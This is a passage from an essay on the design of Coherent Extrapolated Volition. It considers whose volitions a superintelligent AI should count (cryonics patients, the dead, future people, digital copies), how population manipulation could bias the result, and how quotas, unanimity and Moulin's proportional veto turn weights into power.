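### Cryonics patients and people who die waiting

Some people have arranged for a cryonics company to preserve their bodies or brains at very low temperatures after their legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Arbital includes "retrievable cryonics patients (if any)" in the extrapolation base, alongside young children and uncontacted tribes, as powerless people who will be present in the future.

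Whether these patients are dead depends on what death is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a frozen embryo, whose vital activities have stopped but can restart, from something that has lost the capacity for them. Warming the embryo revives it, but bringing back the other would mean restoring a life that had ended. American states generally define death as the irreversible loss of either breathing and circulation or all brain function, and what counts as irreversible may depend on the available technology. If a superintelligence could revive a patient, she was arguably not dead when she was declared dead.

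The AI would have to find out who is retrievable before it knew whom to count. It might examine a preserved brain and extrapolate the patient without waking her, which would give it far better evidence than a diary. Only a few hundred people have been preserved, too few to affect most results. But many more could count as retrievable if a superintelligence claimed it could rebuild people like Szilard from their letters. Designers who want a simple rule should require that enough of the person's own brain has survived, since a reconstruction from letters would fill the gaps with guesses.

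People who die while the system is being built are far more numerous. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* gives 7.64 deaths per 1,000 people in 2024, which is about 63 million a year in a population of 8.2 billion. If a CEV ran five years after an agreement to build it, over 300 million people would die in between.

People who die after the agreement is made have a much better claim than the ancient dead. They were part of the political process at the time, and some of them may have supported the project, or declined to obstruct it, because it promised to count them. Someone who kept her side of the bargain for four years shouldn't lose her share by dying in the fifth. She could also leave good evidence of her volition, such as long interviews, or a brain scan if the technology allowed it. American states already face a small version of this question when a voter mails her ballot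 and dies before election day, and they disagree about whether to count it.

The designers could include everyone alive on the day of the agreement and everyone born between then and the day the AI runs. After five years, the dead would make up only about 3.5% of the base, so they could not outweigh the living. Fixing the date would also remove one reason to hasten anyone's death. The rule would still exclude a man who died the day before the agreement, but any cutoff date would exclude people who died just before it, and this one at least marks when people began to rely on the promise.

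### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky asks whether "the past" should "have a veto over the future" when he discusses letting the programmers look at a CEV's results before it acts. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled each state's white voters on whether black people counted as people. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that.

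The example describes these people as they were, before any extrapolation. With more knowledge and longer thought, many might come to accept what horrified them, so the example is a better argument against letting the dead's actual opinions bind us than against extrapolating their volition. A share of the weight doesn't by itself let the dead block changes, but Yudkowsky's early rules favour a "no" over a "yes", so with 93% of the weight the dead could probably stop almost any change they still disliked on reflection.

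Thomas Jefferson would have given the dead no weight. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not limit the next generation's use of it. Edmund Burke took the opposite view in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), describing society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Madison's reply to Jefferson took a position between the two, arguing that the living inherit improvements as well as land, and that in return for the benefits they owe something to the dead who made them.

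Burke's partnership does not require giving the dead a share. He wanted the living to respect inherited institutions, and people who agreed with him could bring that respect into a CEV as part of their own volitions. Their respect would be based on what the dead actually passed on, so the AI would not have to guess what the dead would think now.

Jefferson's principle supports Yudkowsky's choice of the living, but it also counts against letting them decide everything. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, and he concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. A CEV might shape the world for much longer. If only the people alive when it starts ever have a share, people who have died will eventually govern the living.

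## The unborn, and ways to change the headcount

Giving people born later their own share would keep the dead from governing them indefinitely. But there may be so many future people that the living would hardly count, and who those future people turn out to be depends on what the AI does.

Baum notes that Earth should stay habitable for roughly a few billion years, and other parts of the universe for much longer. Yudkowsky writes of trillions, quadrillions or octillions of future lives. If only one trillion people were still to come and each counted as much as each of the eight billion now alive, the living would have about 0.8% of the total weight. Something that every living person wanted would fail if future people split 50.5 to 49.5 against it and felt equally strongly. With a quadrillion future people, the living would have less than a thousandth of 1%.

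The number of people who have died is fixed, though we know it only roughly, but the number of future people could be zero or astronomical, and the AI would help decide which. It could not survey them, watch them or scan their brains. Baum concludes that someone who already exists would have to stand in for them. If there are enough future people, a small mistake by the stand-in could outweigh everything the living want.

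### People who exist only because of the choice

Derek Parfit described the other difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had someone else. Large policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive. After a century or two, different policies would probably have produced populations with no members in common. Parfit asks how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

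In one of his examples, a community can conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and then much worse for a long time. The people who live in the bad centuries still have lives worth living, and none of them would have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so depletion makes none of them worse off. Most people still think depletion is wrong, but they need some reason other than harm to those particular people.

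Weighting future people by stake is awkward because someone who would exist only under depletion has no life under conservation to compare. Scoring non-existence as zero allows a comparison, but the result is strange. Suppose conservation would create 100 people with lives worth 8 each, and depletion would create 1,000 other people with lives worth 1 each. Under this scoring, each possible person has a stake in the policy that would create her, and depletion wins by 1,000 to 800. The rule favours whichever policy produces enough people, even if their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called a similar result the Repugnant Conclusion.

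### Policies that create their own supporters

The AI's reasoning can become circular even if it ignores stakes and only asks future people what they favour. Suppose it must choose between settling other planets (policy A) and keeping humanity on Earth (policy B). Either policy would lead to 1,000 future people, and 90% of them would approve of the policy they grew up under, even on reflection.

If the AI expects to choose A, it should count the 1,000 future people A will create, who favour A by 900 to 100. If it expects to choose B, it should count the 1,000 different people B will create, who favour B by 900 to 100. Whichever option the AI assumes it will choose wins the vote, so the vote gives no reason to prefer either.

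Counting everyone who might exist under either policy doesn't help much. Each side then has 1,000 supporters, and the living have to break the tie. If A would create 2,000 people instead of 1,000, with the same proportion in favour, A wins 1,900 to 1,100, but only because it creates more people.

The attitudes could also be reversed, with most people born on cramped colonies longing for Earth and most people kept on Earth longing to leave. Then expecting to choose either A or B would give the AI a reason to choose the other. Yudkowsky noticed the general difficulty in 2004. He wanted a CEV to look ahead for parts of the future that people would value and that present mistakes threatened. But a CEV's output is one of the main things shaping that future, and he was still working out how to avoid an infinite recursion.

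Baum suggests that humanity might prefer, even after extrapolation, to stay human and never become technologically enhanced "posthumans". If the designers give posthumans a share in the extrapolated volition anyway, the AI has to balance their desire to exist against living people's desire to remain as they are. The designers' choice could therefore determine whether posthumans ever exist.

Extrapolation would break the circle if both sets of future people came to agree after enough thought. This is possible, but the AI would be choosing their whole upbringing and perhaps their genes, so their considered values could differ as much as their present ones. The maker of a digital mind could directly program it to approve of its own creation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that AIs able to judge their own creation should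 be likely to approve of it. They add that a mind's approval of its own creation is no excuse for making one that will probably suffer, because its maker might have engineered its consent.

Approval from the people a policy creates is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Their disapproval is stronger evidence against it, because the policy shaped them and they still reject it. If most of the people created by policy A would on reflection wish the AI had chosen policy B, that counts against A, even though none of them would have existed under B.

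### Whether the living would care enough

The designers could avoid these puzzles by giving future people no share and trusting the living to care about them. Baum fears that the living would then neglect later generations, and cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted later gains and losses at rates from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, later gains are worth more than present ones, and at an infinite rate they are worth nothing. Even at 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a death today.

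These figures are a poor guide to how extrapolated people would treat their descendants. Many such studies measure how long people will wait for their own money or better health, and Baum attributes much of the variation to differences in method. The economist Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), thought that discounting later enjoyments just because they are later "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". If he was right, people who knew more and thought longer should discount much less.

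Yudkowsky gives another reason for the AI to start with living minds. He thinks future lives are "weightier by far" than present ones, but that the living "carry the seed complexity", meaning that whatever future people value has to grow out of values that exist now. He expects the present generation to make at least some of the key decisions, and to create or become the minds that later reconsider them. His argument doesn't show that the living would sacrifice enough for people who come later.

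How much the living would have to care about future people depends on the sacrifice. Suppose a plan to use up scarce resources would benefit each of eight billion living people by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and harm each of a trillion future people by 0.01. Future people would lose 10 billion in total, and the living would gain 0.8 billion. If 40% of the living object for future people's sake with a strength of 0.3 each, their objections average 0.12 per living person, which exceeds the 0.1 benefit and defeats the plan. If only 30% object, the average is 0.09 and the plan goes ahead. The living can therefore protect future people without caring about them impartially, but a modest change in how many of the living care can reverse the result.

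Living people might also have selfish reasons to look after the future. If the AI let them live for 1,000 years, those who used up resources would suffer from the shortage themselves. But they would also compete with new people for space and energy, and might decide to have very few children. A CEV of the living could then result in very few future people, and those who never came to exist could not object.

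### A fixed share and someone to use it

Designers who doubt that the living would care enough about future people could reserve a fixed share of the total weight for them as a group, say 25%, however many there turn out to be. Nobody could then increase that share by creating more people.

A quarter share could block a policy that would ruin future people's lives, though it would do little about small losses spread over enormous numbers of people. Under the resource plan, the living gain 0.1 on average, which comes to 0.075 when multiplied by their 75% share. Future people lose 0.01 on average, which comes to 0.0025 when multiplied by their 25%. The plan wins, although the future's total loss is more than 12 times the living's total gain. Future people would have to lose more than 0.3 on average before their share could stop it. Someone who thinks that a trillion small losses should never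 outweigh a large one may be content with that result.

Somebody also has to decide what the reserved share supports. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Those bodies must respond publicly to the recommendations but can decline to follow them. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. Her opposition may have helped, but she could not have stopped the road by herself.

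Tyler John and William MacAskill go further in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They propose official assessments of how laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies that consider the future, and a legislative chamber devoted to future generations. The chamber's power, like the 25% share, would not grow with the number of people it represented. But its members would all be living people, and later politicians could close it. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

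An AI might represent future people better than a legislator could, but it would face the same circularity if it used their share to choose between A and B. It could avoid this by using the share only for things that almost any future person would want, such as a habitable environment, freedom from torture and the ability to change the rules they live under. It would then hardly matter who is born, since people would need air under either option. If these common interests don't settle the choice between the planets and Earth, the AI should leave the reserved share unused.

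I would prefer a reserved share with these limits to relying entirely on living people's concern for future people, because it gives some protection if the living are selfish. The share would still depend on a trustee's judgement about future people's interests, since no future person would have expressed a view. Alternatively, each person could join the base at birth, as Moret suggests for all sentient beings. The AI would then have an actual mind to extrapolate, though a newborn's mind would give it little to work with at first. But anyone who can influence how many people are born, and to whom, could then influence later decisions.

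### Changing the population to change the answer

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) studies how people might get the answer they want from an AI that follows society's values. He uses "manipulation" for any action that moves the result towards what the person acting wants, including honest persuasion. He sorts his examples in a table by what the action changes and whether it does so through the system's design or its operation.

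| | Through the design | Through the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | No separate example |

Extrapolation should correct some attempts to manipulate how people's wishes are measured, since a person who knew more would see through a loaded question or a lie. It does much less to correct manipulation of who gets counted, because an AI cannot extrapolate the wishes of someone who has been left out, or whose killers have destroyed her brain.

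Baum imagines two countries, one that spends its money on AI research and one that spends it on weapons. The first builds an AI and, with good intentions, tells it to follow the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first country, and the AI follows the attackers' values. The builders' fairness gave the second country a new reason to attack. If the builders had told the AI to follow only their own values, killing them would not have made it follow anyone else's. Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder and the scale of killing required would usually deter people, but that a state could be tempted to try if the AI were powerful enough. An attacker might also misjudge the consequences. Governments considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which would endanger the attacker too.

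Under a rule that counts all living adults, the killing doesn't make the count wrong, because the victims no longer have standing. Baum says we can still condemn the killing if society has outlawed it through a process that reflects its members' values, or if we appeal to an ethical theory that does not depend on collective choice. In a dictatorship without such a process, only the second objection remains. The attackers might, on reflection, condemn themselves and want to honour their victims' wishes. But if they would still approve of the massacre, a CEV of the survivors would reward it.

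Past killings have already changed the population that a CEV would count. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger part of humanity. Baum adds that they tend to place more value on nonhuman life and future generations than other populations, so the killings may have made a CEV less favourable to both. Imported diseases also killed many Indigenous people, so it is hard to estimate how many descendants they would have had without the violence.

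Births change the count more slowly. Baum cites Israel's long-standing fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilised members of particular groups. If a group of 40 doubles while a rival group of 60 stays the same size, its share of the population rises from 40% to 57%. With people, such a shift usually takes decades, so a sudden announcement that a CEV is coming would leave little time for it.

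Designers can also change the headcount without any births or deaths, by choosing the rule for who counts. Baum points out that several such rules are ethically defensible, so a designer could work out which one favours her own opinions and then defend it on principle. She might argue for including children because she believes they deserve a voice, or because a survey showed that they would agree with her. Her argument could be sound in either case, so the public would have difficulty telling which was her real reason.

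### Minds that can copy themselves

*Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could exist as software and copy themselves at will. With enough hardware, a single digital mind that doubled its numbers every hour could have more than eight billion copies after 33 hours, enough to outnumber humanity.

Leaving all AIs out of the base would not fully solve this, since some of the digital minds might be copies of people who already had a share. It might also be unjust. Baum compares excluding AIs merely because they would outvote everyone else to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. But including every copy would let whoever could afford the most hardware decide the outcome. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* described a similar choice within a digital society. Giving each copy a vote would mean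 severely restricting the creation of legal copies, and people who wanted copies would have a strong reason to make them without votes, leaving a disenfranchised majority.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally produced copies, even if each copy had the same moral status as any other mind. This would remove much of the reason to make them, but it would also penalize the copies for their makers' offense.

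Mass production would also make digital voters easier to corrupt. If a billion copies share the same weakness, as Baum warns, one successful attack could change the values of all of them.

### What the defences leave out

Fixing the extrapolation base at a set date would deal with several of these problems. If the base is everyone alive on 1 January of some year, copies made on 2 January don't count. The date should be no later than the announcement, because if designers announced in January that they would count everyone alive in December, every faction would have most of a year to change who was alive.

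A date by itself would not protect people from being killed. In Baum's two-country example, the victims would still be members of the base, but if the attack destroyed their brains, the AI might have only letters and public records to extrapolate from. The designers would need to make good records of people's minds before an attack and store them where an attacker could not reach them. Such records would be extremely intrusive, and an attacker might try to alter them instead of killing anyone.

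The date would also exclude everyone born after it. When considering people who die while waiting, it seemed fair to admit children born between the agreement and the day the AI runs, but admitting them would again allow a campaign to raise births. At about 130 million births a year, five years would add roughly 650 million people, or 7% of the base. The designers could give all these children together a fixed share of about that size. A group with more births would get more of that share, but its children could not get more than 7% of the total weight, however many there were. People born after the AI runs would have to rely on the reserved share or on other people's concern for them.

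For digital minds, the designers could give one share to each lineage, meaning an original and all its copies. If a mind had 99 copies, each of the 100 would hold a hundredth of a share, so copying would bring no extra influence. This fits Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related instances might hold some rights collectively. But Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and the answer might change with time. After 50 years of separate friendships and work, two copies could differ as much as siblings. Identical twins each get a full vote even though they began as one embryo, so the lineage rule would undercount such copies.

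Giving diverged copies full shares would create another loophole, because a maker could alter each copy slightly and call it a new person. The designers might grant a new share only to an independent mind that took about as long, and cost about as much, to produce as a child does to raise. That would make vote-buying slow and expensive, but it would also exclude a new and independent mind if someone had found a way to make it quickly or cheaply.

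Another defence is to restore the shares of anyone killed to change the result. Suppose 60 people favour one future and 40 favour another, and the 40 kill 30 of their opponents. The survivors favour the second future by 40 to 30, but restoring the victims' shares returns the count to 60 to 40, so the killers gain nothing. Taking away the killers' shares as well might deter them further, but taking away a whole country's shares would be unjust if most of its people had killed nobody.

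To restore victims' shares, the designers would have to draw a line between killing and other deaths. If the AI restored only the shares of murder victims, it would leave out people who died because a government let them starve, and children who never existed because their parents had been forcibly sterilised. Those children have no identifiable volition to restore. The designers could give more weight to the surviving members of the group instead, but the survivors might not want what the missing people would have wanted.

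The same difficulty affects any attempt to correct for the genocide of Indigenous peoples. If a people of one million would otherwise have numbered ten million, giving each living member ten shares would restore the group's influence. But living individuals would then no longer count equally, and their weights would depend on a population estimate that nobody can make with confidence. Other peoples who have suffered massacres could also make similar claims. Restoring only the shares of people killed after the cut-off date would be far simpler. It would remove the reward for a new massacre but wouldn't correct for the effects of earlier ones.

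## How weight turns into power to decide or to block

In a weighted sum, giving someone more weight gives them more power, because their preferences make up more of the total. But Yudkowsky's AI would also need a certain amount of agreement before it acted. Under a rule like that, someone with hardly any weight can have a veto, and a lot of weight can still leave a person with little power.

### Who can change the result

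The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* gives a well-known example. Three members, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes, the quota, to pass. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because B and C cannot pass anything without A, even together, and A needs the support of only one of them, which can be either.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's power by counting how often she is critical to a group that has enough votes to pass a proposal, meaning that the group would fall below the quota without her. Here the groups with enough votes are AB, AC and ABC. Both members of AB are critical, and so are both members of AC. In ABC only A is critical, because A and either of the others have enough votes without the third. A is therefore critical three times, and B and C once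 each. The index is each member's share of these five cases, so A has 3/5 and B and C have 1/5 each.

Changing the quota changes these shares, although everyone has the same votes as before.

| Quota | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 52 to 99 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a quota of 52, A and C together are one vote short, so C can never affect the result. LibreTexts' *Weighted Voting* calls such a member a dummy. At 100, every proposal needs all three members, so C has as much power as A. As the quota rises, C therefore goes from ordinary member to dummy to veto holder. XYZ Homework's *Math in Society* gives a different order, describing a rising quota as moving each member from dummy to ordinary member to veto holder.

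C's share is larger at a quota of 100 than at 51, but she doesn't decide the result more often. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, warn against comparing shares under different rules, because the total amount of power also changes. They prefer to measure how often a member's vote would be decisive if everyone else voted at random, as the British scientist Lionel Penrose had proposed before Banzhaf. A and B can vote in four combinations, and C is decisive in one of them under either quota. Her share rises only because A is decisive in three of four cases at a quota of 51 but in one of four at 100.

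C gains power to stop proposals. The sociologist James Coleman separated a member's power to prevent action from her power to initiate it. The first is the share of passed proposals she could have stopped by changing her vote, and the second is the share of failed proposals she could have rescued the same way. If all eight combinations of votes are equally likely, raising the quota from 51 to 100 raises C's power to prevent from 1/3 to 1 and lowers her power to initiate from 1/5 to 1/7.

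These effects mostly disappear in a majority vote among billions of people who decide independently. Penrose argued that when there are many voters and none has much of the total weight, the ratio between two people's power approaches the ratio between their weights, so someone with double the weight would have roughly double the power. Felsenthal and Machover say that his proof is faulty but that the result holds in many cases.

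The effects return when people vote in blocs. Banzhaf criticised a county board in New York whose six members, as he described it, had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and needed 16 to pass anything. Any two of the three largest members could reach 16, and no group could reach it without two of them. The other three members together had a sixth of the votes but no power. A religion or a nation whose members agreed after extrapolation could end up in the same position.

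### How a quota changes the dispute over weights

If a proposal needs a share *q* of the total weight to pass, any group with more than 1 − *q* can block it. With a quota of 90%, any group with more than 10% of the weight has a veto.

Suppose a group makes up 12% of the population, everyone has equal weight, and the group can block proposals on its own. If the designers halve its members' weights, its share falls to about 6% and it needs allies to block anything. If they double the weights instead, its share rises to about 21%, but it gains no blocking power because it could already block alone. A small change in weight can therefore matter a lot when a group's share is near the blocking threshold, and hardly at all otherwise.

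Under unanimity, weights make no difference. Everyone in the extrapolation base, and no one else, can block a proposal, whether their weight is 1 or 0.0001. This rules out using small weights as a compromise. Someone who thinks a chimpanzee should count for a tenth of a person can accept including one at a weight of 0.1 when weighted preferences are added up. Under unanimity, that chimpanzee would have the same veto as a human being, and the only way to give it less power would be to keep it out of the base. Arguments about moral status or stake would become arguments about membership, and people would have more reason to exclude anyone they considered a borderline case.

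Unanimity would also change what people could gain by manipulating the population. Copying yourself would not increase your power to block, since one veto is enough. But killing a single person could be more rewarding than under majority rule if hers was the only veto.

### Why a "no" needs less support

Yudkowsky set no quota for consensus, but he wanted it to be easier for people to block a future than to bring one about. The AI should need less consensus to avoid a narrow range of futures than a wide one, and more to bring about a narrow range than a wide one.

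Suppose the AI needs 80% of the weight to carry out a plan and 10% to prevent a specific outcome. A group with 21% can then stop the AI's plans. A group with 10% can go further and have the AI stop other people's plans. Arbital relies on this second power when it predicts that a small but strongly opposed part of humanity should be able to prevent cruelty to animals, since the AI would have to restrain people who wanted to be cruel.

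The same power is less attractive if the 10% want to stop people from marrying outside their religion. Yudkowsky's rules offer some protection, because strong disagreement from everyone else would weaken the group's case. But the AI would still need to know which side was saying "no". One group might ask it to prevent anyone from building on the Moon, while another asked it to prevent anyone from keeping the Moon empty. Both could say they were preventing something, and both could meet the 10% threshold.

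A default would settle which demand counts as a change, but it would favour whoever liked it. The AI would also need a way to measure how narrow a range of futures is. Someone could list countless ways to leave the Moon empty, just as they could list countless ways to build cities on it, even though an empty Moon sounds like one specific outcome.

Fixed thresholds also do little for very small groups. A people of one million is about 0.012% of humanity, so it could not meet either threshold on its own. To block an outcome it feared, it would need either other people's support or a rule that lowered the threshold much further for sufficiently specific outcomes.

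### The case for unanimity

Giving every individual a veto would protect even a lone dissenter. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this for public spending in *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1896). Parliament would vote on each project together with the taxes to pay for it, and the proposal would need nearly unanimous approval to pass. He reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost will leave everyone better off. If nobody can find one, the project may not be worth doing.

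With the earlier dam, seven people gained 1 each and three homeowners lost 10 each, so no payment could have made it acceptable to everyone. Suppose instead that cheap electricity were worth 10 to each of the seven. They would gain 70, enough to pay each homeowner 15 and keep 25. Under majority vote, the seven would also get this dam, but they wouldn't have to pay anyone.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh the harm that other people's decisions can do to you against the time and effort needed to reach agreement. A larger required majority reduces the harm but makes agreement harder. Only unanimity ensures that nobody can impose a decision on you. Buchanan and Tullock still expect people to choose smaller majorities for many purposes, because a single holdout can demand most of the benefit. If two of the homeowners have accepted 15 each, the third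 can ask for almost all of the remaining 40.

A CEV would make some kinds of agreement easier to reach. The AI could explore billions of possible bargains without anyone having to meet, and extrapolated people would be less likely to reject a good offer by mistake. But knowing more wouldn't stop a selfish person from holding out for a better deal. The AI also couldn't easily compensate someone who wanted a distant galaxy left untouched for its own sake and had no use for anything else the AI could offer.

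### When doing nothing is the harm

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that a unanimity rule favours whatever happens if people fail to agree. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), he argued that requiring everyone's consent to a change does not protect people from conditions they never consented to. By refusing consent, one person who benefits from those conditions can keep them in place for everyone else.

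An earlier model by Rae helps explain the disagreement. As Felsenthal and Machover describe it, a voter can lose because a proposal she opposes passes or one she supports fails. Rae treated these losses as equally important and looked for the rule that made them least likely. If nine people each vote for or against a proposal at random, each gets the outcome she voted for about 64% of the time under simple majority rule. Under unanimity she gets it only slightly more than half the time, because nearly every proposal fails, including the ones she supports.

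Defenders of unanimity can reply that having an AI impose something on you may be worse than having it withhold something you want, especially if its mistake is permanent. This is also the best defence of Yudkowsky's preference for a "no", and it supports having the AI shut down safely if it finds no coherence.

But a safe shutdown protects people only from the AI. If the AI could cure ageing, a single objector out of eight billion could let tens of millions of deaths a year continue, even without wanting anyone to die. She might object on principle to interfering with nature, or hope to receive something in exchange for her consent. A healthy person could also hold out longer than a dying one, so equal vetoes would not give them equal bargaining power.

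Designers could avoid some of these cases by dividing up decisions. The objector could refuse the cure for herself but have no say over whether others took it. This wouldn't work for diverting an asteroid, because the AI cannot protect everyone except the people who object. A rule that lets anyone insist on inaction seems very hard to defend when a threat is shared and waiting is dangerous.

Yudkowsky demoted his own rules about agreement because a veto over harmful plans could also stop people from replacing a harmful procedure.

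### Moulin's proportional veto

The economist Hervé Moulin developed an alternative in the early 1980s. His proportional veto gives larger groups more power to block, and even a majority cannot block everything it dislikes. If there are *n* equally weighted people and *m* options, a group of *t* people can block

⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1 options

The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number, unless the number is already whole. With 100 people and 10 options, a group of 25 gets 10 × 25/100 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3. The group can block one fewer than that, so it can block two options. A group of 10 can block none, and a group of 11 can block one. All 100 people together can block nine, so one option always remains.

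A group can veto an option only if all its members prefer the same sufficiently large set of alternatives to it. The 25 people can therefore rule out the two options they all consider worst, but they would need more people to block a third, even if it would also ruin their lives. The proportional veto divides up the power to block options, which is weaker protection than a guarantee that nobody will suffer a particular harm.

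Suppose 60 people want as much of the Moon as possible covered with cities and 40 want as little as possible. The options are cities on all of it, two-thirds of it, one-third of it, or none. A majority vote would cover the whole Moon. Under the proportional veto, the 40 can block one option, so they block cities on all of it. The 60 can block two, so they block the options of no cities and cities on one-third. That leaves cities on two-thirds of the Moon.

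This rule also works with unequal weights. Giving someone a weight of 2 is like counting her as two people with identical preferences, so designers can replace *t*/*n* with the group's share of the total weight. The next table varies the weight of each person who wants an empty Moon and keeps everyone else's at 1.

| Weight of each of the 40 | Their share | Options they can block | Options the 60 can block | Share of the Moon with cities |
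|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 2 | Two-thirds or all |
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 2 | Two-thirds |
| 2 | 57% | 2 | 1 | One-third |

More weight gives a group more influence here, but it doesn't let either side take everything. If the options were more finely divided, the compromise would follow the two groups' shares more closely. The rule uses only people's rankings, so it doesn't require a common scale for their utilities. But it also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so 40 people who mildly prefer an empty Moon get as much protection as 40 who would be heartbroken to lose it.

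### Applying the veto to an endless list of options

Nobody could list all the options for a CEV, and recent work on language models deals with the same difficulty. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, turns participants' opinions into possible group statements and uses a voting rule to choose among them. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this rule can favour a slight majority too readily, and propose choosing statements by the proportional veto instead.

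A language model can produce an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure a set of statements by the probability that the model produces one of them, instead of counting them. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that makes up more than 70% of the model's output. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea that avoiding a narrower range of futures should take less agreement. The proportional veto makes the idea exact, because a group can rule out only a share of the output smaller than its share of the voters.

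To find an acceptable statement, the method draws a random sample of statements and then draws voters at random, one at a time. Each voter removes the statement she likes least among those left, until only one remains. The sample needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the population. By Chooi and colleagues' formula, about 11,000 statements and about as many voter draws are enough for a tolerance of ten percentage points with 95% confidence. No human could search thousands of statements for the one she likes least, but an AI with a model of each person could do it for them.

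Chooi and colleagues tested the approach with ChatGPT, which wrote the statements and supplied the preferences of imaginary people with different backgrounds. Their method reliably found statements that no sizeable group could block, while common rules, such as choosing the statement with the most first-place votes, sometimes did much worse. Statements that a language model wrote specifically to find common ground also did well, unless the model had poor information about the population. Since the voters were imaginary, these results are weak evidence of whether real people would accept the chosen statements.

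Whoever sets the probabilities of the options has a lot of influence over the result. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. Under the proportional veto, a minority with more than 1% of the voters could block the insult. If the model produced the insult half the time, the minority would need more than half of the voters, so with only two equally likely options, the proportional veto is the same as majority rule.

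Adding terrible options to the list would weaken people's vetoes too. Suppose someone adds four to the four plans for the Moon, and everyone ranks them last. With eight options, the 40 people can block three and the 60 can block four, but both groups would use their vetoes on the terrible options. All four original plans would survive, including cities on the whole Moon. Before counting vetoes, designers could remove any option that everyone ranks below the same other option. They would still have to decide how finely to divide the remaining options, and someone could make her favourite plan harder to block by listing a hundred slightly different versions of it.

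### Vetoes for infants and future people

Infants and future people cannot use a veto, so the rule must specify who would use it for them. Under unanimity, giving parents their children's vetoes would achieve almost nothing, because each parent already has one. Parents could still block anything they opposed and allow anything they favoured, including plans that harmed their children. Under the proportional veto, by contrast, parents with many children would gain extra power to block, just as they gain extra votes as proxies in an election.

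An independent trustee could disagree with the parents, but a trustee with a veto for all two billion children would have more power than any parent. A veto is also a poor way to meet an infant's most urgent needs, because it could stop the AI from handing her to dangerous people but could not make anyone feed or vaccinate her. To protect her from neglect, the rule would need to give the trustee some power to require action.

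Future people have more use for a veto, since the living can do them permanent damage before they exist. Under the earlier proposal to reserve 25% of the weight for future people, their trustee could block every plan alone if the AI needed 80% to act, because the living would have only 75%. If the AI needed 70%, the trustee could block a plan only with the support of more than 5% of the total weight, or about one living person in 15.

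The AI could act as trustee by extrapolating what almost any child or future person would want. But if it misunderstood their needs when designing a plan, it might make the same mistake when deciding whether to veto that plan. A panel of people, helped by a separately built AI, would provide a better check. The panel could veto only plans that threatened basic interests, and it could have to explain which interest was at risk. It would also need a rule for how many trustees must agree to a veto. If any one of nine could veto a plan, a single stubborn or corrupt trustee could stop everything, but if all nine had to agree, someone who wanted a dangerous plan to pass would need to win over only one.

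## Letting the extrapolated process reset its own weights

Designers who cannot settle on the right weights might start the AI with some reasonable ones and let the people it extrapolates choose better ones. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this, and wrote that programmers "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time."

He compares the task to building an AI that can improve its own code, whose builders don't have to know what the improvements will be. The extrapolated people could even change who counts. If the majority volition favoured citizenship for chimpanzees, for example, chimpanzees would join in the next round.

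### Who votes on who votes

Seth Baum replies that designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out". A process can reconsider whom to count, but how it does so depends on how the designers set it up. His example is that women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In his later paper on manipulation, Baum says that deriving the starting weights from society's values is circular, because the weights help determine what those values turn out to be.

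Suppose a population is half men and half women. All the women and 40% of the men want women to have the vote, and the other 60% of the men do not. If only men can vote at first, they reject women's suffrage by 60 to 40, and they will reject it again however often they repeat the vote. If everyone can vote at first, 70% are in favour and women keep the vote. In both cases the voters confirm the arrangement they started with.

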